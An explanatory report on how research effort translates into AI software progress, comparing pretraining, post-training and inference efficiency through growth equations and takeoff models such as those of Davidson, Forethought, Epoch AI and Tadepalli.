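# Returns to research effort in AI pretraining, post-training and inference efficiency

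## What the kinds of software progress are, and what returns to effort means

Software progress means any improvement in AI systems that does not come from more or better hardware. It includes new model designs, better training methods and data, better ways of using a finished model, and cheaper ways of running one. The other main source of progress is growth in computing power, or "compute", which companies get by buying more or better chips.

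Software progress has been fast. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, estimates that the training compute a language model needs to reach a fixed level of capability falls several-fold each year, with very wide error bars. Researchers know much less about how much research effort that progress takes, meaning people's work and the compute they use for experiments. They know even less about whether the same effort produces more progress in one part of the field than in another. This comparison matters more now that AI companies are giving research tasks to AI systems. On a fixed stock of chips, reducing the compute needed to run those systems lets a company run more of them at once. Making the next model more efficient to train has no such direct effect, though it may lead to a more capable AI researcher.

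### How developers make and run a language model

A language model is a neural network, which is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. Current models have billions of them. Given some text, the model predicts what comes next. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model predicts each of trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from those before it, while a training algorithm adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. A pretrained model can continue a newspaper article convincingly, but it may well respond to a question with more questions, because text on the internet often follows one question with another.

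Post-training is all the training after pretraining. Developers fine-tune the model on examples of the behaviour they want. They then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever led to high-scoring attempts. Scaffolding is the software around the trained model: tools, memory, prompts, and the loops that feed the model's output back to it so it can work through a long task. Inference is running the model, which uses compute for every token the model reads or writes.

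*Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an openly released model from the Allen Institute for AI, gives one example of how training time divides between pretraining and post-training. Pretraining the flagship model took about 47 days, mostly on 1,024 GPUs (the chips that do the arithmetic), and post-training took about 9 days. The team ran each post-training stage several times with different settings, because theory offers less guidance about which settings will work in post-training than in pretraining.

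Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, count improvements at each of these stages as software progress. In pretraining, data filtering removes poor web pages so that the model learns as much from less text. In post-training, reinforcement learning from human feedback has people rate a model's answers and trains the model towards the ones they prefer. This method turned models that imitated internet text into assistants. A simple scaffolding improvement is connecting the model to a web browser. During inference, quantization stores the parameters at lower numerical precision so that the same chip produces more tokens per second.

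In practice the kinds of software progress overlap. A developer who finds a more efficient way to train can use the gain to make a model that performs as well as the last one and costs less to run, which is roughly how Eth and Davidson describe the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-3.5 Turbo. Or the developer can make a more capable model at the same cost or a higher one, as with GPT-4. It still helps to distinguish training efficiency from inference efficiency. Training efficiency is how little compute it takes to train a model to a fixed level of capability. Inference efficiency is how little compute it takes to run a model on a fixed task at a fixed level of performance. Epoch AI notes that only inference efficiency affects how many AI systems a given stock of chips can run, and that most estimates of software progress concern training.

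### Effective compute

Researchers usually measure an improvement in training by the compute it saves. Suppose a laboratory needs 10^24 arithmetic operations to train a model to a certain test score, and a new data filter halves that number. The filter then has a compute multiplier of 2. Effective compute is physical compute times this multiplier. If the laboratory uses the filter and still trains with 10^24 operations, its effective compute is 2 × 10^24, and the model should do as well as one trained without the filter on twice as many operations.

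Epoch AI draws this as a graph of capability against training compute, on which a better method shifts the whole curve to the left by the same amount at every scale. But some methods help large training runs more than small ones, and a multiplier for such a method means little without the scale at which it was measured.

Distillation, the training of a smaller or cheaper model on the outputs of a stronger one, poses a different problem for the idea of effective compute. Epoch AI gives the example of a field that has never trained a model with more than 10^25 operations. Distillation lets a developer reproduce existing capabilities with much less compute, so the curve moves left. Effective compute would then imply that a distilled model trained with the full 10^25 operations exceeds existing capabilities, but such a model does not.

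Gains from post-training and scaffolding can also be expressed as a multiplier, meaning how much more training compute the plain model would have needed to match the improved one. Inference gains can't be measured this way. Quantizing a model reduces the compute needed for each answer but not the compute used to train it, so the natural unit is compute per task. A tenfold gain in one unit is not equivalent to a tenfold gain in the other, and the multipliers alone are not enough to decide how to trade them off.

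### The growth equation and the threshold at 1

To connect progress with effort, researchers borrow an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to explain productivity growth in whole economies. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, apply it to several areas of software, among them a chess engine. It reads:

(1/A) × dA/dt = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ

The left side is the growth rate of A, the efficiency of the software. I is the research input at that moment, and θ is a constant that sets the overall pace. The exponent λ accounts for duplicated work. When λ is below 1, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the pace, because some of them pursue the same ideas. The exponent β represents ideas getting harder to find, so a given input produces a lower growth rate when A is higher.

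*GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses default values for software of 0.4 for λ and 0.32 for β. With those values, doubling the research input speeds up progress by about a third, and each doubling of efficiency then slows it by about a fifth unless the input grows. Neither exponent is reliable on its own. The model's developers allow for roughly a factor of ten of uncertainty in β. They derived β from the ratio λ/β, for which they consider the evidence more reliable, and took that ratio, 1.25, from Erdil and colleagues.

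The ratio λ/β is r, the returns to research effort. It is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. At r = 1, doubling cumulative effort doubles efficiency. At r = 2, it multiplies efficiency by four, and at r = 0.5, by about 1.4.

Ideas get harder to find, so while people do the research, efficiency keeps growing at a steady rate only if the research input also keeps growing, whether r is above or below 1. The value of r matters more once AI systems supply the input, because A then feeds back into I. Suppose that the chips are fixed and that doubling efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers they can run. Replacing I with A turns the right side of the equation into θ × A^(λ−β). If λ is larger than β, meaning r is above 1, the growth rate rises as efficiency rises, and progress accelerates without new hardware or people. If r is below 1, the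 growth rate falls.

Eth and Davidson make the same point with a toy model. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and after a certain number of papers efficiency doubles, so the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers.

- In their first case the doublings take 2, 6 and 18 papers. The workforce doubles each time but the work triples, so the doublings take 2 months, then 3, then 4.5.
- In their second case each doubling takes only half as many papers again as the one before. The first takes 2 months, the next 1.5, and the one after that a little over 1.

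Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but the difficulty grows faster than the workforce only in the first, where each doubling takes three times as much work as the last and r is about 0.63. In the second, each doubling takes 1.5 times as much work as the last and r is about 1.7. Taken literally, the second case implies infinite efficiency after 8 months, which is impossible. Eth and Davidson expect r to fall eventually as software approaches physical limits, but they see no particular reason why those limits should be close to the level of the first systems able to automate research.

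Progress can still be fast at first when r is below 1. In another of their examples, r is 0.7 and the first doubling after full automation takes a month. The next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so the five doublings together give a roughly thirtyfold gain in under a year.

The threshold at 1 depends on assumptions that may fail. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives the condition for self-sustaining acceleration as a product of three terms that must exceed 1: the returns to research (r), how strongly research effort responds to AI capability, and how strongly capability responds to efficiency. The condition reduces to r exceeding 1 only if the other two terms multiply to 1. It also matters which efficiency A stands for. Substituting A for I works directly for inference efficiency, which determines how many copies fit on the chips,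 but much of the evidence on r comes from training efficiency. Eth and Davidson acknowledge that their main evidence, a study of image recognition, measured the efficiency of training the systems and not of running them, so its value of r doesn't apply directly to the threshold.

### Why fast progress and high returns are different things

Estimating r does not require separate values for λ and β if effort and efficiency both grow at constant percentage rates. On such a path the growth rate of A stays the same from year to year, so the drag from harder ideas (β times the growth rate of efficiency) must exactly offset the push from rising effort (λ times the growth rate of effort). It follows that

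r = λ/β = (growth rate of efficiency) / (growth rate of research effort)

with both growth rates in logarithms. Cumulative effort eventually grows at the same rate as yearly effort on this path, which is why the formula agrees with the definition in terms of doublings.

In one hypothetical field, efficiency grows 3-fold a year while effort grows 2.3-fold, so the returns are ln 3 / ln 2.3, or about 1.3. In a second field, efficiency grows only 1.3-fold a year while effort grows 1.1-fold, so the returns are ln 1.3 / ln 1.1, or about 2.75. The second field has about twice the returns of the first, but it progresses more slowly because hardly any researchers have been added to it. Doubling cumulative effort would raise efficiency about 2.5-fold in the first field and almost 7-fold in the second.

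Some rough data show a similar pattern. Eth and Davidson cite an analysis of algorithms across computer science in which the median rate of improvement was 28% a year on large problems. They compare this with growth of around 7% a year in American programming jobs and computer science degrees, which gives an r of about 4. For image recognition, where training efficiency doubled about every nine months, they report a median estimate of 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. The estimated returns are therefore higher in the area that improved much more slowly. They advise particular caution about the figure of 4, which seems right because jobs and degrees are a loose proxy for the effort that went into improving algorithms.

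High returns may also run out, sooner for some kinds of work than for others. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a kernel, the low-level program that carries out a model's arithmetic on a chip. A kernel that already runs at 50% of the chip's theoretical maximum can at most double in speed, whatever the earlier returns were.

### The shared denominator

The formula uses two growth rates for each kind of progress, one for efficiency and one for research effort. Researchers have separate efficiency figures by kind, though their quality varies. Some studies track pretraining, and others track the cost of running a model. For effort, researchers mostly have totals, such as a company's headcount, its stock of chips, or the number of people in a research field.

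The estimate of r by Cunningham and colleagues shows how the result depends on which kinds of progress are counted. They divide ln 3 by ln 3 and get 1. The 3 in the numerator is an estimate of yearly efficiency growth in pretraining. The 3 in the denominator comes from the growth of total staff at leading AI companies and of the world's stock of AI chips, which serve every kind of research and many other purposes. They also list other estimates, including one of 10-fold yearly growth for all stages of training together. Using that in the numerator with the same denominator would give an r of about 2.1. Cunningham and colleagues call their calibration very rough and acknowledge that they had little data.

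Using a laboratory's total effort to estimate returns is imprecise, and it is misleading when we compare kinds of progress. If we divide the growth rates of pretraining efficiency and inference efficiency by the same growth in total effort, the ratio between the results is just the ratio between the two growth rates. The kind that improved faster will always seem to have higher returns, even if it improved faster only because more effort went into it.

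The shortcut does no harm if each kind's share of total effort has stayed constant, because effort on each kind has then grown at the same rate as the whole. But shares can change. Suppose a laboratory's total effort grows 2.3-fold in a year while the share going to inference rises from 5% to 10%, so that effort on inference grows 4.6-fold. If inference efficiency tripled over the same year and both growth rates persisted for a while, using the growth of total effort would put r at 1.3, while correctly using the growth of inference effort would put it at 0.7, on the other side of the threshold. Such shifts can be abrupt. Cunningham and colleagues quote a July 2026 statement by OpenAI that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. This is a change in the type of input, not the subject of the research, but it gives some reason to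 doubt that shares stay constant.

The level of effort matters as well as its growth. Because r is measured in doublings, and a small total takes less work to double, the same team can get very different results in two areas with the same r. Suppose inference research has taken 100 researcher-years so far and pretraining research 1,000, and r is 1 for both. Another 100 researcher-years would double inference efficiency but raise pretraining efficiency by a tenth.

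No public source appears to split an AI company's research staff or research spending into pretraining, post-training, scaffolding and inference. Cunningham and colleagues reviewed the available data in September 2026. They say the composition of experiment compute is unclear, and they have no data on the compute companies use to run AI systems for research. They ask companies to publish figures for both kinds of compute, by domain and over time, along with staff numbers that separate researchers from engineers.

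The problem is an old one outside AI. Erdil and colleagues quote the economist Nicholas Bloom and his co-authors, who wanted to include the falling price of light in their study of research productivity. Bloom's team gave up because they could not construct a data series covering all the relevant research, which included work on generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs. Erdil and colleagues add that the choice between a narrow and a broad count of researchers matters most in a young field, where a narrow count often grows far faster than a broad one because it starts from almost nothing.

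The closest thing to a split of research effort between pretraining and post-training covers only compute, at one open laboratory. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) reports the GPU time used to build the Olmo 3 models. Pretraining the larger of the two models took about 1.05 million of the 1.49 million GPU-hours in the final training runs, so post-training took less than a third. Generating synthetic training data took a further 4.9 million hours on a different type of chip, so those hours are not directly comparable. These figures mostly measure the compute used to carry out a training recipe, whereas research effort in the growth equation is the work of finding the recipe. The paper's overall tally gives that development work as a single line.

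## How growth models turn efficiency gains into more AI researchers

Suppose an AI company has enough chips to run 10,000 AI researchers at once. If its engineers cut the compute needed to run the model by two-thirds, the same chips can run 30,000. If they instead make training three times more efficient, the number stays at 10,000, because the existing model still takes as much compute to run. The company can use the training gain to get a smarter next model from the same amount of training compute, or to train the model it had planned with a third of the compute. If that training run would have occupied as many chips as the researchers do, the second option frees enough chips for about 6,700 more researchers until the run would have ended.

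Growth models of AI takeoff (the period in which AI goes from having large economic effects to doing nearly all cognitive work) have to put these options on a single scale. Their scales differ so much that the same ninefold gain in training efficiency can count as no extra researchers or as 800,000.

### Training costs and running costs in Davidson's model

In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson (2023) separates the compute needed to train an AI from the compute needed to run it. Software progress means better ideas and algorithms for training, and doubling the level of software halves the compute needed to train AGI. Davidson defines AGI as AI that can readily do virtually all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional. His best guess is that training AGI takes 10,000 times as much effective compute as training an AI that can do a fifth of those tasks,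 weighted by economic value.

The model also tracks how much compute is available for running AI systems. Davidson's full *Takeoff speeds report* illustrates why this matters with an AI that can perform half of all cognitive tasks but replaces almost nobody, because there is only enough compute to run one copy. The number of AGIs the world can run is the number of operations per second its chips can perform, divided by the number that one AGI requires. Two AGIs that took the same effective compute to train could therefore replace very different numbers of people if one needed ten times as much compute to run.

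Davidson did not expect running costs to delay automation for long. In 2023 an A100 chip rented for about $1 an hour, and ten of them roughly matched a standard estimate of the human brain's computing power, 10^15 operations per second. He acknowledged that the first AI able to do a valuable task might be very expensive to run. Eth and Davidson later gave an example in which early systems have to think for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought, so 10 million of them do the work of only a few thousand experts. In that case, inference efficiency would largely determine when automation starts to matter.

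### From cheaper training to cheaper running

A gain in training efficiency can also reduce the compute needed to run a model, provided that some of the gain comes from making the model smaller. Training takes about 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Running the trained model takes about 2 × N operations per token, regardless of D. Training takes three times as many operations per token because it also involves calculating how to adjust each parameter.

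Now suppose researchers find a method that reaches the same capability with a ninth of the training compute.

- If N and D each fall to a third, running the model also costs a third as much, and the chips that ran 10,000 researchers run 30,000.
- If N stays the same and D falls to a ninth, the chips still run 10,000.
- If D stays the same and N falls to a ninth, they run 90,000.

For example, a better data filter may only reduce the number of training tokens needed, while a better model design may reach the same capability with fewer parameters.

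Eth and Davidson use the even split for improvements that work by making models smaller. They base it on the 2022 Chinchilla paper by Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, which found that developers should increase parameters and tokens in equal proportion as their training budget grows. But that finding concerns how to spend compute with a given method, and doesn't establish whether the methods researchers discover will save parameters or tokens. The even split is therefore a convenient assumption that could be wrong in either direction.

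Some improvements, such as quantization, help only with running models. Eth and Davidson therefore expect training efficiency and inference efficiency to grow at roughly similar rates overall. Their one direct comparison comes from OpenAI's study of image recognition, in which training efficiency doubled every 16 months and inference efficiency every 15. For language models, they put both doubling times at about 6 months, but this is not independent evidence that the rates match, because they split the difference between estimates of about 8 months for training and about 4 months for inference. The inference estimate also includes the effects of cheaper hardware and lower profit margins.

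A training gain can reduce the number of AI researchers. By the Chinchilla rule, as Eth and Davidson apply it, a developer who uses a ninefold training gain to increase capability would train a model three times larger. That model takes three times as much compute to run, so the same chips run about 3,300 researchers instead of 10,000. Each is smarter, and the developer has to judge whether the trade is worth it. The developer can't count the whole gain twice, once as models that need less compute and once as better models, so Eth and Davidson don't add the two rates together.

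They think better models have mattered more than cheaper ones. Most of AI's growing economic importance over the past decade came from new capabilities, and developers tend to use the most powerful model they have. They concede that the comparison is somewhat biased against efficiency, since the new capabilities also came from more hardware.

### One level of software for everything

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), a paper from a research organisation that studies the transition to very advanced AI, combines all of these gains in one quantity, S, the level of software. Leaving out constants that only set the units, its equations are:

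dS/dt = R^λ × S^(1−β)

R = L^α × C^(1−α)

L = S

The first equation is the growth equation from the previous section, with research input R. The second makes R a combination of cognitive labour L and experiment compute C, with α as the weight on labour. The third sets L proportional to software, because AI systems now do all the research, while C stays fixed.

Putting the three together, the growth rate of S is proportional to S^(λα−β), and each doubling of S takes 2^(β−λα) times as long as the one before. Progress accelerates if λα is larger than β, so the returns to research effort become

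r = λα/β

The earlier formula, λ/β, did not include α. Adding α lowers r because software progress increases the supply of labour but not the supply of chips for experiments. With α at 0.5, a field whose λ/β is 1.6 has an r of only 0.8.

Forethought's median for r is 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. Its median assumptions for λ and α are 0.6 and 0.5, which imply a β of 0.25 when r is 1.2. Each doubling then takes about 3% less time than the last, so progress barely accelerates. With the same λ and α, each doubling takes 37% longer than the last if r is 0.4 and 14% less time if r is 3.6. Forethought also assumes that r declines steadily to zero as software approaches its limits, so an r that starts at 1.2 drops below 1 after software has covered a sixth of the distance to those limits. Forethought gives about a 60% chance that progress accelerates at all after the initial boost from automation.

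In this model, the threefold inference gain from the opening example triples the number of researchers, which immediately multiplies the pace of software progress by 3^(0.6 × 0.5), or about 1.4. The pace less than triples because some of the researchers duplicate each other's work and all of them share the same experiment compute.

In Forethought's definition, S doubles when the same compute can run twice as many copies of the AI. An improvement in capability or speed also counts as a doubling if it speeds up AI progress as much as doubling the number of copies would. This definition makes L proportional to S, so the hard empirical question is how many copies a smarter model is equivalent to. It also means that, in the growth model, a quantization method and a new training algorithm that each double S have the same effect, apart from the delay while the company trains a new model.

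### What a smarter model is worth in copies

Forethought starts from the training-efficiency estimate of r = 1.4 for image recognition and converts it into a figure for copies of AI models. When training efficiency doubles, a developer with a fixed budget gets a model that would previously have had to be about 1.4 times larger, which saves half a doubling in running costs. The model is also more capable, so it gets more done with each unit of inference compute. Forethought puts this effect at about 1.2 doublings based on toy machine-learning experiments and about 2 based on studies of human productivity. Adding the half doubling gives totals of 1.7 and 2.5. Forethought settles on 2, which raises r from 1.4 to 2.8.

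Including post-training and scaffolding then raises r to about 4, and holding experiment compute fixed lowers it to 3. It falls to 1.7 because a fixed stock of chips would end the easy gains that researchers have found at each new scale of hardware. Forethought subtracts another 0.5 because it expects returns to worsen by 2030, and arrives at 1.2.

Whether r is above or below the threshold of 1 depends on how many doublings of copies each doubling of training efficiency is worth. If we use the toy experiments' figure of 1.7 instead of 2 and leave the other steps unchanged, r is almost exactly 1. With the figure of 2.5 from human productivity, r is 1.5. If a doubling of training efficiency were worth only one doubling of copies, r would be 0.6, and progress would slow down.

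Forethought checks its result in an appendix that counts only reductions in running costs. It again starts from an r of 1.4, then lowers this to about 1 because, under the Chinchilla rule, training efficiency can grow up to twice as fast as inference efficiency. It then raises the estimate to between 1 and 2 to account for techniques such as distillation, quantization, pruning (removing parameters from a trained model) and sending easy tasks to smaller models. Forethought concludes that r is fairly likely to be above 1 even without capability gains.

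That conclusion seems too strong. The appendix leaves out the three reductions that took the main estimate from 4 to 1.2. Applying them in the same proportion would lower the range of 1 to 2 to between 0.3 and 0.6. Research on running costs arguably needs less experiment compute, but dropping the reduction for experiment compute altogether would only raise the range to between 0.4 and 0.8. Eth and Davidson also list direct estimates for software whose running efficiency researchers have measured: 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming and 3.5 for programs that solve logical satisfiability problems. However, none of this software relies on deep learning, the method behind current AI.

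Epoch AI has a different way of comparing training with copies, which it calls "train once, deploy many". A company can train a model once and run any number of copies, whereas a human expert's education benefits one person. Epoch AI writes output as a function f of training compute T and inference compute I. It assumes that doubling I doubles output, because the company can run twice as many copies. It also assumes that the company can cut training compute by a factor of x and keep output the same by increasing inference compute by a factor of x^c. Cutting training compute to one unit then gives f(T, I) = f(1, I × T^c). Since output is proportional to inference compute, it is proportional to I × T^c.

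Epoch AI's earlier work suggests that c is around 1, with substantial uncertainty. In its example, a company spends 10^26 operations on training and 10^26 on inference. Doubling the inference compute doubles output, and doubling the training compute as well doubles it again. Twice the total compute therefore produces four times the output, which economists call increasing returns to scale.

Epoch AI acknowledges that the argument has limits. Developers can usually trade training for inference compute over only a few orders of magnitude. Increasing returns only require the trade to work while training and inference compute stay within a fixed ratio of each other, but they stop once further training no longer improves performance on the task. The assumption that twice the copies produce twice the output is more doubtful for research than for work such as answering customers' questions, and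 Forethought's λ of 0.6 is inconsistent with it.

Epoch AI's argument is about additional chips, but if a training gain is equivalent to more training compute, the formula also gives how many copies the gain is worth. The table compares the results of this formula and the other rules for a ninefold training gain, starting from 10,000 researchers.

| Rule | Researchers, or their equivalent |
|---|---|
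| Same capability, savings in tokens only | 10,000 |
| Same capability, savings split evenly between parameters and tokens | 30,000 |
| Epoch AI's trade-off with c = 1 | 90,000 |
| Forethought's conversion, two doublings of copies per doubling of training efficiency | 810,000 |

The figures of 10,000 and 30,000 are numbers of copies that would actually be running. The two larger figures include a judgement about how much a better model's work is worth.

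### The estimate of 25-fold to 75-fold growth a year

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, apply a similar conversion to current trends. They measure AI research effort by the number of remote human researchers who would contribute as much. They estimate that inference efficiency improves 10-fold a year and the compute available for inference grows 2.5-fold, so the number of AI researchers at a given level of ability could grow 25-fold a year. They then multiply by 3 for post-training, using an informal estimate from Anthropic, and get 75-fold a year. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year.

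They support the figure of 10 with a price comparison and a theoretical argument. The price of running a model at least as good as GPT-3.5 fell from $20 to about $0.04 per million tokens in under three years, a drop of almost 10-fold a year. But prices also fall because chips get cheaper, and the growth in inference compute already includes the effect of better chips.

The theoretical argument is that effective training compute also grows by more than 10-fold a year, and that doubling it very roughly halves the compute needed for inference. A footnote in the same paper instead uses the Chinchilla rule, under which halving inference compute takes a fourfold increase in effective training compute. The footnote also cites a study of a board game in which each tenfold increase in training compute reduced inference compute about 15-fold. That result would support the main text, although a board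 game is very different from a language model. Under the footnote's square-root rule, 10-fold growth in effective training compute reduces inference compute only about 3.2-fold, which lowers the 25-fold estimate to about 8-fold and the 75-fold estimate to about 14-fold.

The extra factor of 3 for post-training is the weakest part. Anthropic's estimate is in units of training compute, and tripling that is not the same as tripling the number of researchers. MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves note that many post-training methods work by making better use of more inference compute. A model that reasons for longer before it answers may do better research, but the same chips can run fewer copies of it.

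Much of the 25-fold growth comes from hardware. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that physical training compute grows 4.5-fold a year, while better algorithms raise training efficiency only 3-fold. With a fixed stock of chips, software would still contribute that 3-fold gain and perhaps a further 3-fold from post-training. If we treat the combined ninefold gain like a pretraining gain and split it evenly between parameters and tokens, the number of AI researchers triples each year, before any gains specific to inference. That is still much faster than the human research workforce grows.

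### Whether many weaker researchers can replace a better one

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect even 75 to be too low, because a company could run fewer but smarter researchers. They point out that the most productive researchers in some fields achieve hundreds of times as much as their peers, judging mainly by citations. They also mention Garry Kasparov's 1999 chess game against "the world", which he won even though four world-class players suggested moves for the other side and tens of thousands of participants analysed and voted on them. Both examples are weak evidence, because citations also reflect reputation and voting on each move is a poor way to combine many people's work. Still, if some number of weaker players could match Kasparov's ability, tens of thousands of them should have had a good chance of exceeding it.

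Under Forethought's parameters, adding researchers speeds up software progress less than making them think faster by the same factor. Forethought defines full automation as replacing each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times faster. Having 30 times as many researchers multiplies the pace of software progress by 2.8, while 30 times the thinking speed multiplies it by 5.5. Reaching 5.5 with extra copies alone would take about 290 times as many researchers. When Forethought asked five AI researchers about full automation, in which total labour grows 900-fold, the typical estimate was that overall AI progress would be only about 5 times faster, and the answers ranged from 2 to 20.

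Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, divides a gain in effective compute into copies, speed and quality. Forethought reports his estimate that a millionfold increase might mean 1,000 times as many copies, each thinking 4 times faster and significantly more capable. Forethought applies this to 30,000 AI researchers at the level of top experts, each thinking at 30 times human speed. They would become 30 million researchers thinking at 120 times human speed, each about three times as far ahead of the top human expert as that expert is of a median one.

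Under Forethought's conversion, a millionfold gain in training efficiency, or 20 doublings, counts as 40 doublings of S, which is as much labour as a trillion times as many copies would supply. Greenblatt's thousandfold increase in copies accounts for about 10 of the 40. The fourfold increase in speed accounts for 2, or a little over 3 if speed is worth as much more than copies as Forethought's parameters imply. The remaining 27 or so would have to come from quality. The comparison is loose because Greenblatt's figures are for effective compute in general, but it suggests that most of the growth in labour in Forethought's model comes from better AI researchers rather than more of them. The estimate of how much that improvement is worth is based on the toy experiments and the studies of human productivity.

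Using a single S also implies that enough copies can make up for any shortfall in quality. This is plausible for searching code for bugs or running many small experiments in parallel, but much less so for a problem that no copy of the current model can solve. In that case, tripling the number of copies may achieve nothing until someone trains a better model. A growth model by Tadepalli drops this assumption and requires efficiency and capability to improve together.

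## A model in which efficiency and capability must both improve

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) rejects the assumption that enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. That assumption implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli instead treats research as a large set of tasks, only some of which AI can do. Extra copies of a model help only with those tasks, and people still have to do the rest.

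In this model, AI progress would keep accelerating with a fixed number of chips and human researchers only if AI became able to do more of the tasks and also produced more per unit of compute on the tasks it could already do. Fast progress of one kind can't make up for slow progress of the other.

### Research as a set of complementary tasks

The technology level, A, follows the same growth equation as in the earlier models, where λ accounts for duplicated work and β for ideas getting harder to find. But Tadepalli builds research output, R, from tasks that complement each other. A laboratory that writes code ten times faster but designs experiments no faster soon has more code than it can use. The parameter σ measures how well extra output on one task makes up for a shortage on another. At σ = 0, extra output doesn't help at all, and it helps more as σ approaches 1.

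Nobody has measured σ for AI research. Tadepalli uses 0.61, the value in *GATE*. The nearest evidence concerns the trade-off between researchers and the compute they use for experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025) studied this trade-off in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* and got opposite answers from two versions of their model.

Two quantities describe the AI:

- Capability, α, is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. People have to do the rest, and their share, 1 − α, shrinks in proportion to A^(−μ).
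- Efficiency, ν, is the output that one unit of inference compute produces on a task AI can do. It grows in proportion to A^η.

Multiplying ν by the laboratory's stock of inference compute gives its AI labour, X, in units of human researchers. If the laboratory also has L human researchers and divides everyone's time as well as possible, research output is

R = [α^(1/σ) × X^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−α)^(1/σ) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

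This holds until α reaches X/(L+X). Beyond that point, output stays at L + X however many more tasks AI learns to do.

The table applies the formula to a laboratory with 1,000 human researchers. Each entry is the number of human researchers who would produce as much without AI.

| Share of tasks AI can do | AI labour worth 10,000 researchers | AI labour worth 100,000 researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,300 | 5,500 |
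| 90% | 11,000 | 68,000 |

Suppose the laboratory starts with an output of 4,300. Making its AI ten times more efficient raises output to about 5,500, and even unlimited AI labour would raise it only to 5,900, because people still have to do half the tasks. If AI instead learns to do 90% of the tasks but becomes no more efficient, output rises to about 11,000. Output then equals the laboratory's total labour, so automating the remaining tasks would add almost nothing. If AI becomes ten times more efficient and also learns to do 90% of the tasks, output reaches 68,000.

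### Why the smaller return governs

The same two limits determine what happens in the long run. Output can't exceed total labour, L + X, and X grows in proportion to A^η. Nor can it exceed L / (1−α)^(1/(1−σ)), the most that the laboratory could produce with unlimited AI labour while people do the remaining tasks. This human limit grows in proportion to A^(μ/(1−σ)). Output eventually grows only as fast as the slower-growing limit, and putting each limit into the growth equation gives a separate return:

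r_E = λη/β

r_C = λμ/((1−σ)β)

The efficiency return, r_E, is the number of times AI labour doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. The capability return, r_C, is the number of times the human limit doubles for the same doubling of effort. Progress keeps accelerating only if both are above 1, and the smaller one determines how strongly progress speeds up or slows down.

Suppose r_E is 3 and r_C is 0.8. Each doubling of cumulative effort multiplies AI labour by eight but raises the human limit only 1.7-fold, which is too little to sustain the next doubling. The tasks that only people can do make up a growing share of the cost of research until they determine its pace, which economists call a Baumol effect.

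In the reverse case, AI soon becomes able to do nearly everything, but AI labour grows only 1.7-fold with each doubling of effort. Each newly automated task takes compute from the others, so the fixed supply of chips must cover more and more tasks. Efficiency gains increase the number of AI researchers, so Tadepalli compares them to population growth.

The smaller return sets the limit only in the long run, and the other kind of progress may matter more at first. For the laboratory with an output of 4,300, a 1% increase in AI labour raises output by about 0.2%, while a 1% cut in the share of tasks left to people raises it by about 1.6%. More capable AI would therefore help this laboratory most, even if efficiency later became the tighter limit.

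### From time horizons to capability growth

To estimate r_C, Tadepalli needs to know how quickly the share of tasks left to people is shrinking. No public list of AI research tasks shows which ones AI can do. Anthropic has sorted its own model research into 378 categories and rated how far AI has automated each, but it has published only overall shares.

Tadepalli uses time horizons instead. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, gives models software and research tasks and measures how long skilled people take to do the same tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is how long people take to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. To convert horizons to capability, Tadepalli assumes that a model can do every research task shorter than its horizon and no longer ones. The conversion also weights tasks by the hours they take, so α becomes the share of research hours that AI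 can replace.

To estimate how much of the remaining work a longer horizon covers, Tadepalli assumes that task lengths above four hours follow a Pareto distribution. This means that each time the length doubles, the same fraction of the remaining hours is in still longer tasks. That fraction is about 40% in METR's tasks, so each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work still left to people.

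Horizons have doubled every 131 days since 2023, which is growth of 1.93 log points a year (the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor). Some of the growth came from larger training runs. Tadepalli attributes 46% of the growth to software, which is enough to shrink the human share of research hours by about 69%, or 1.16 log points, a year. Judging by staff numbers at AI laboratories since late 2022, research effort grows by 0.86 log points a year, a factor of about 2.4. Dividing 1.16 by 0.86 × (1−σ) gives an r_C of about 3.45.

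This estimate depends on very few long tasks. Only 15 of the 96 tasks in the sample take people more than four hours, and none takes more than 18.5 hours. If the distribution is instead fitted from one hour upwards, each doubling of the horizon automates only 30% of the remaining work, and r_C falls to about 1.4. Setting σ to 0 has nearly the same effect. If both changes are right, r_C is only about 0.5.

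METR's tasks also have automatic scoring and a clearly defined scope, which much real research lacks. If models do worse on messier work, they can replace fewer research hours than their horizons suggest. That alone wouldn't lower r_C, which depends on how fast the human share shrinks, not on its size. But r_C would be lower if messy work were also automated more slowly.

### What the calibration shows

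Tadepalli's baseline for efficiency is growth of 0.92 log points a year, a factor of about 2.5. Dividing this by 0.86 gives an r_E of 1.07, so each doubling of cumulative research effort makes AI about 2.1 times more efficient, which is barely enough to sustain the next doubling.

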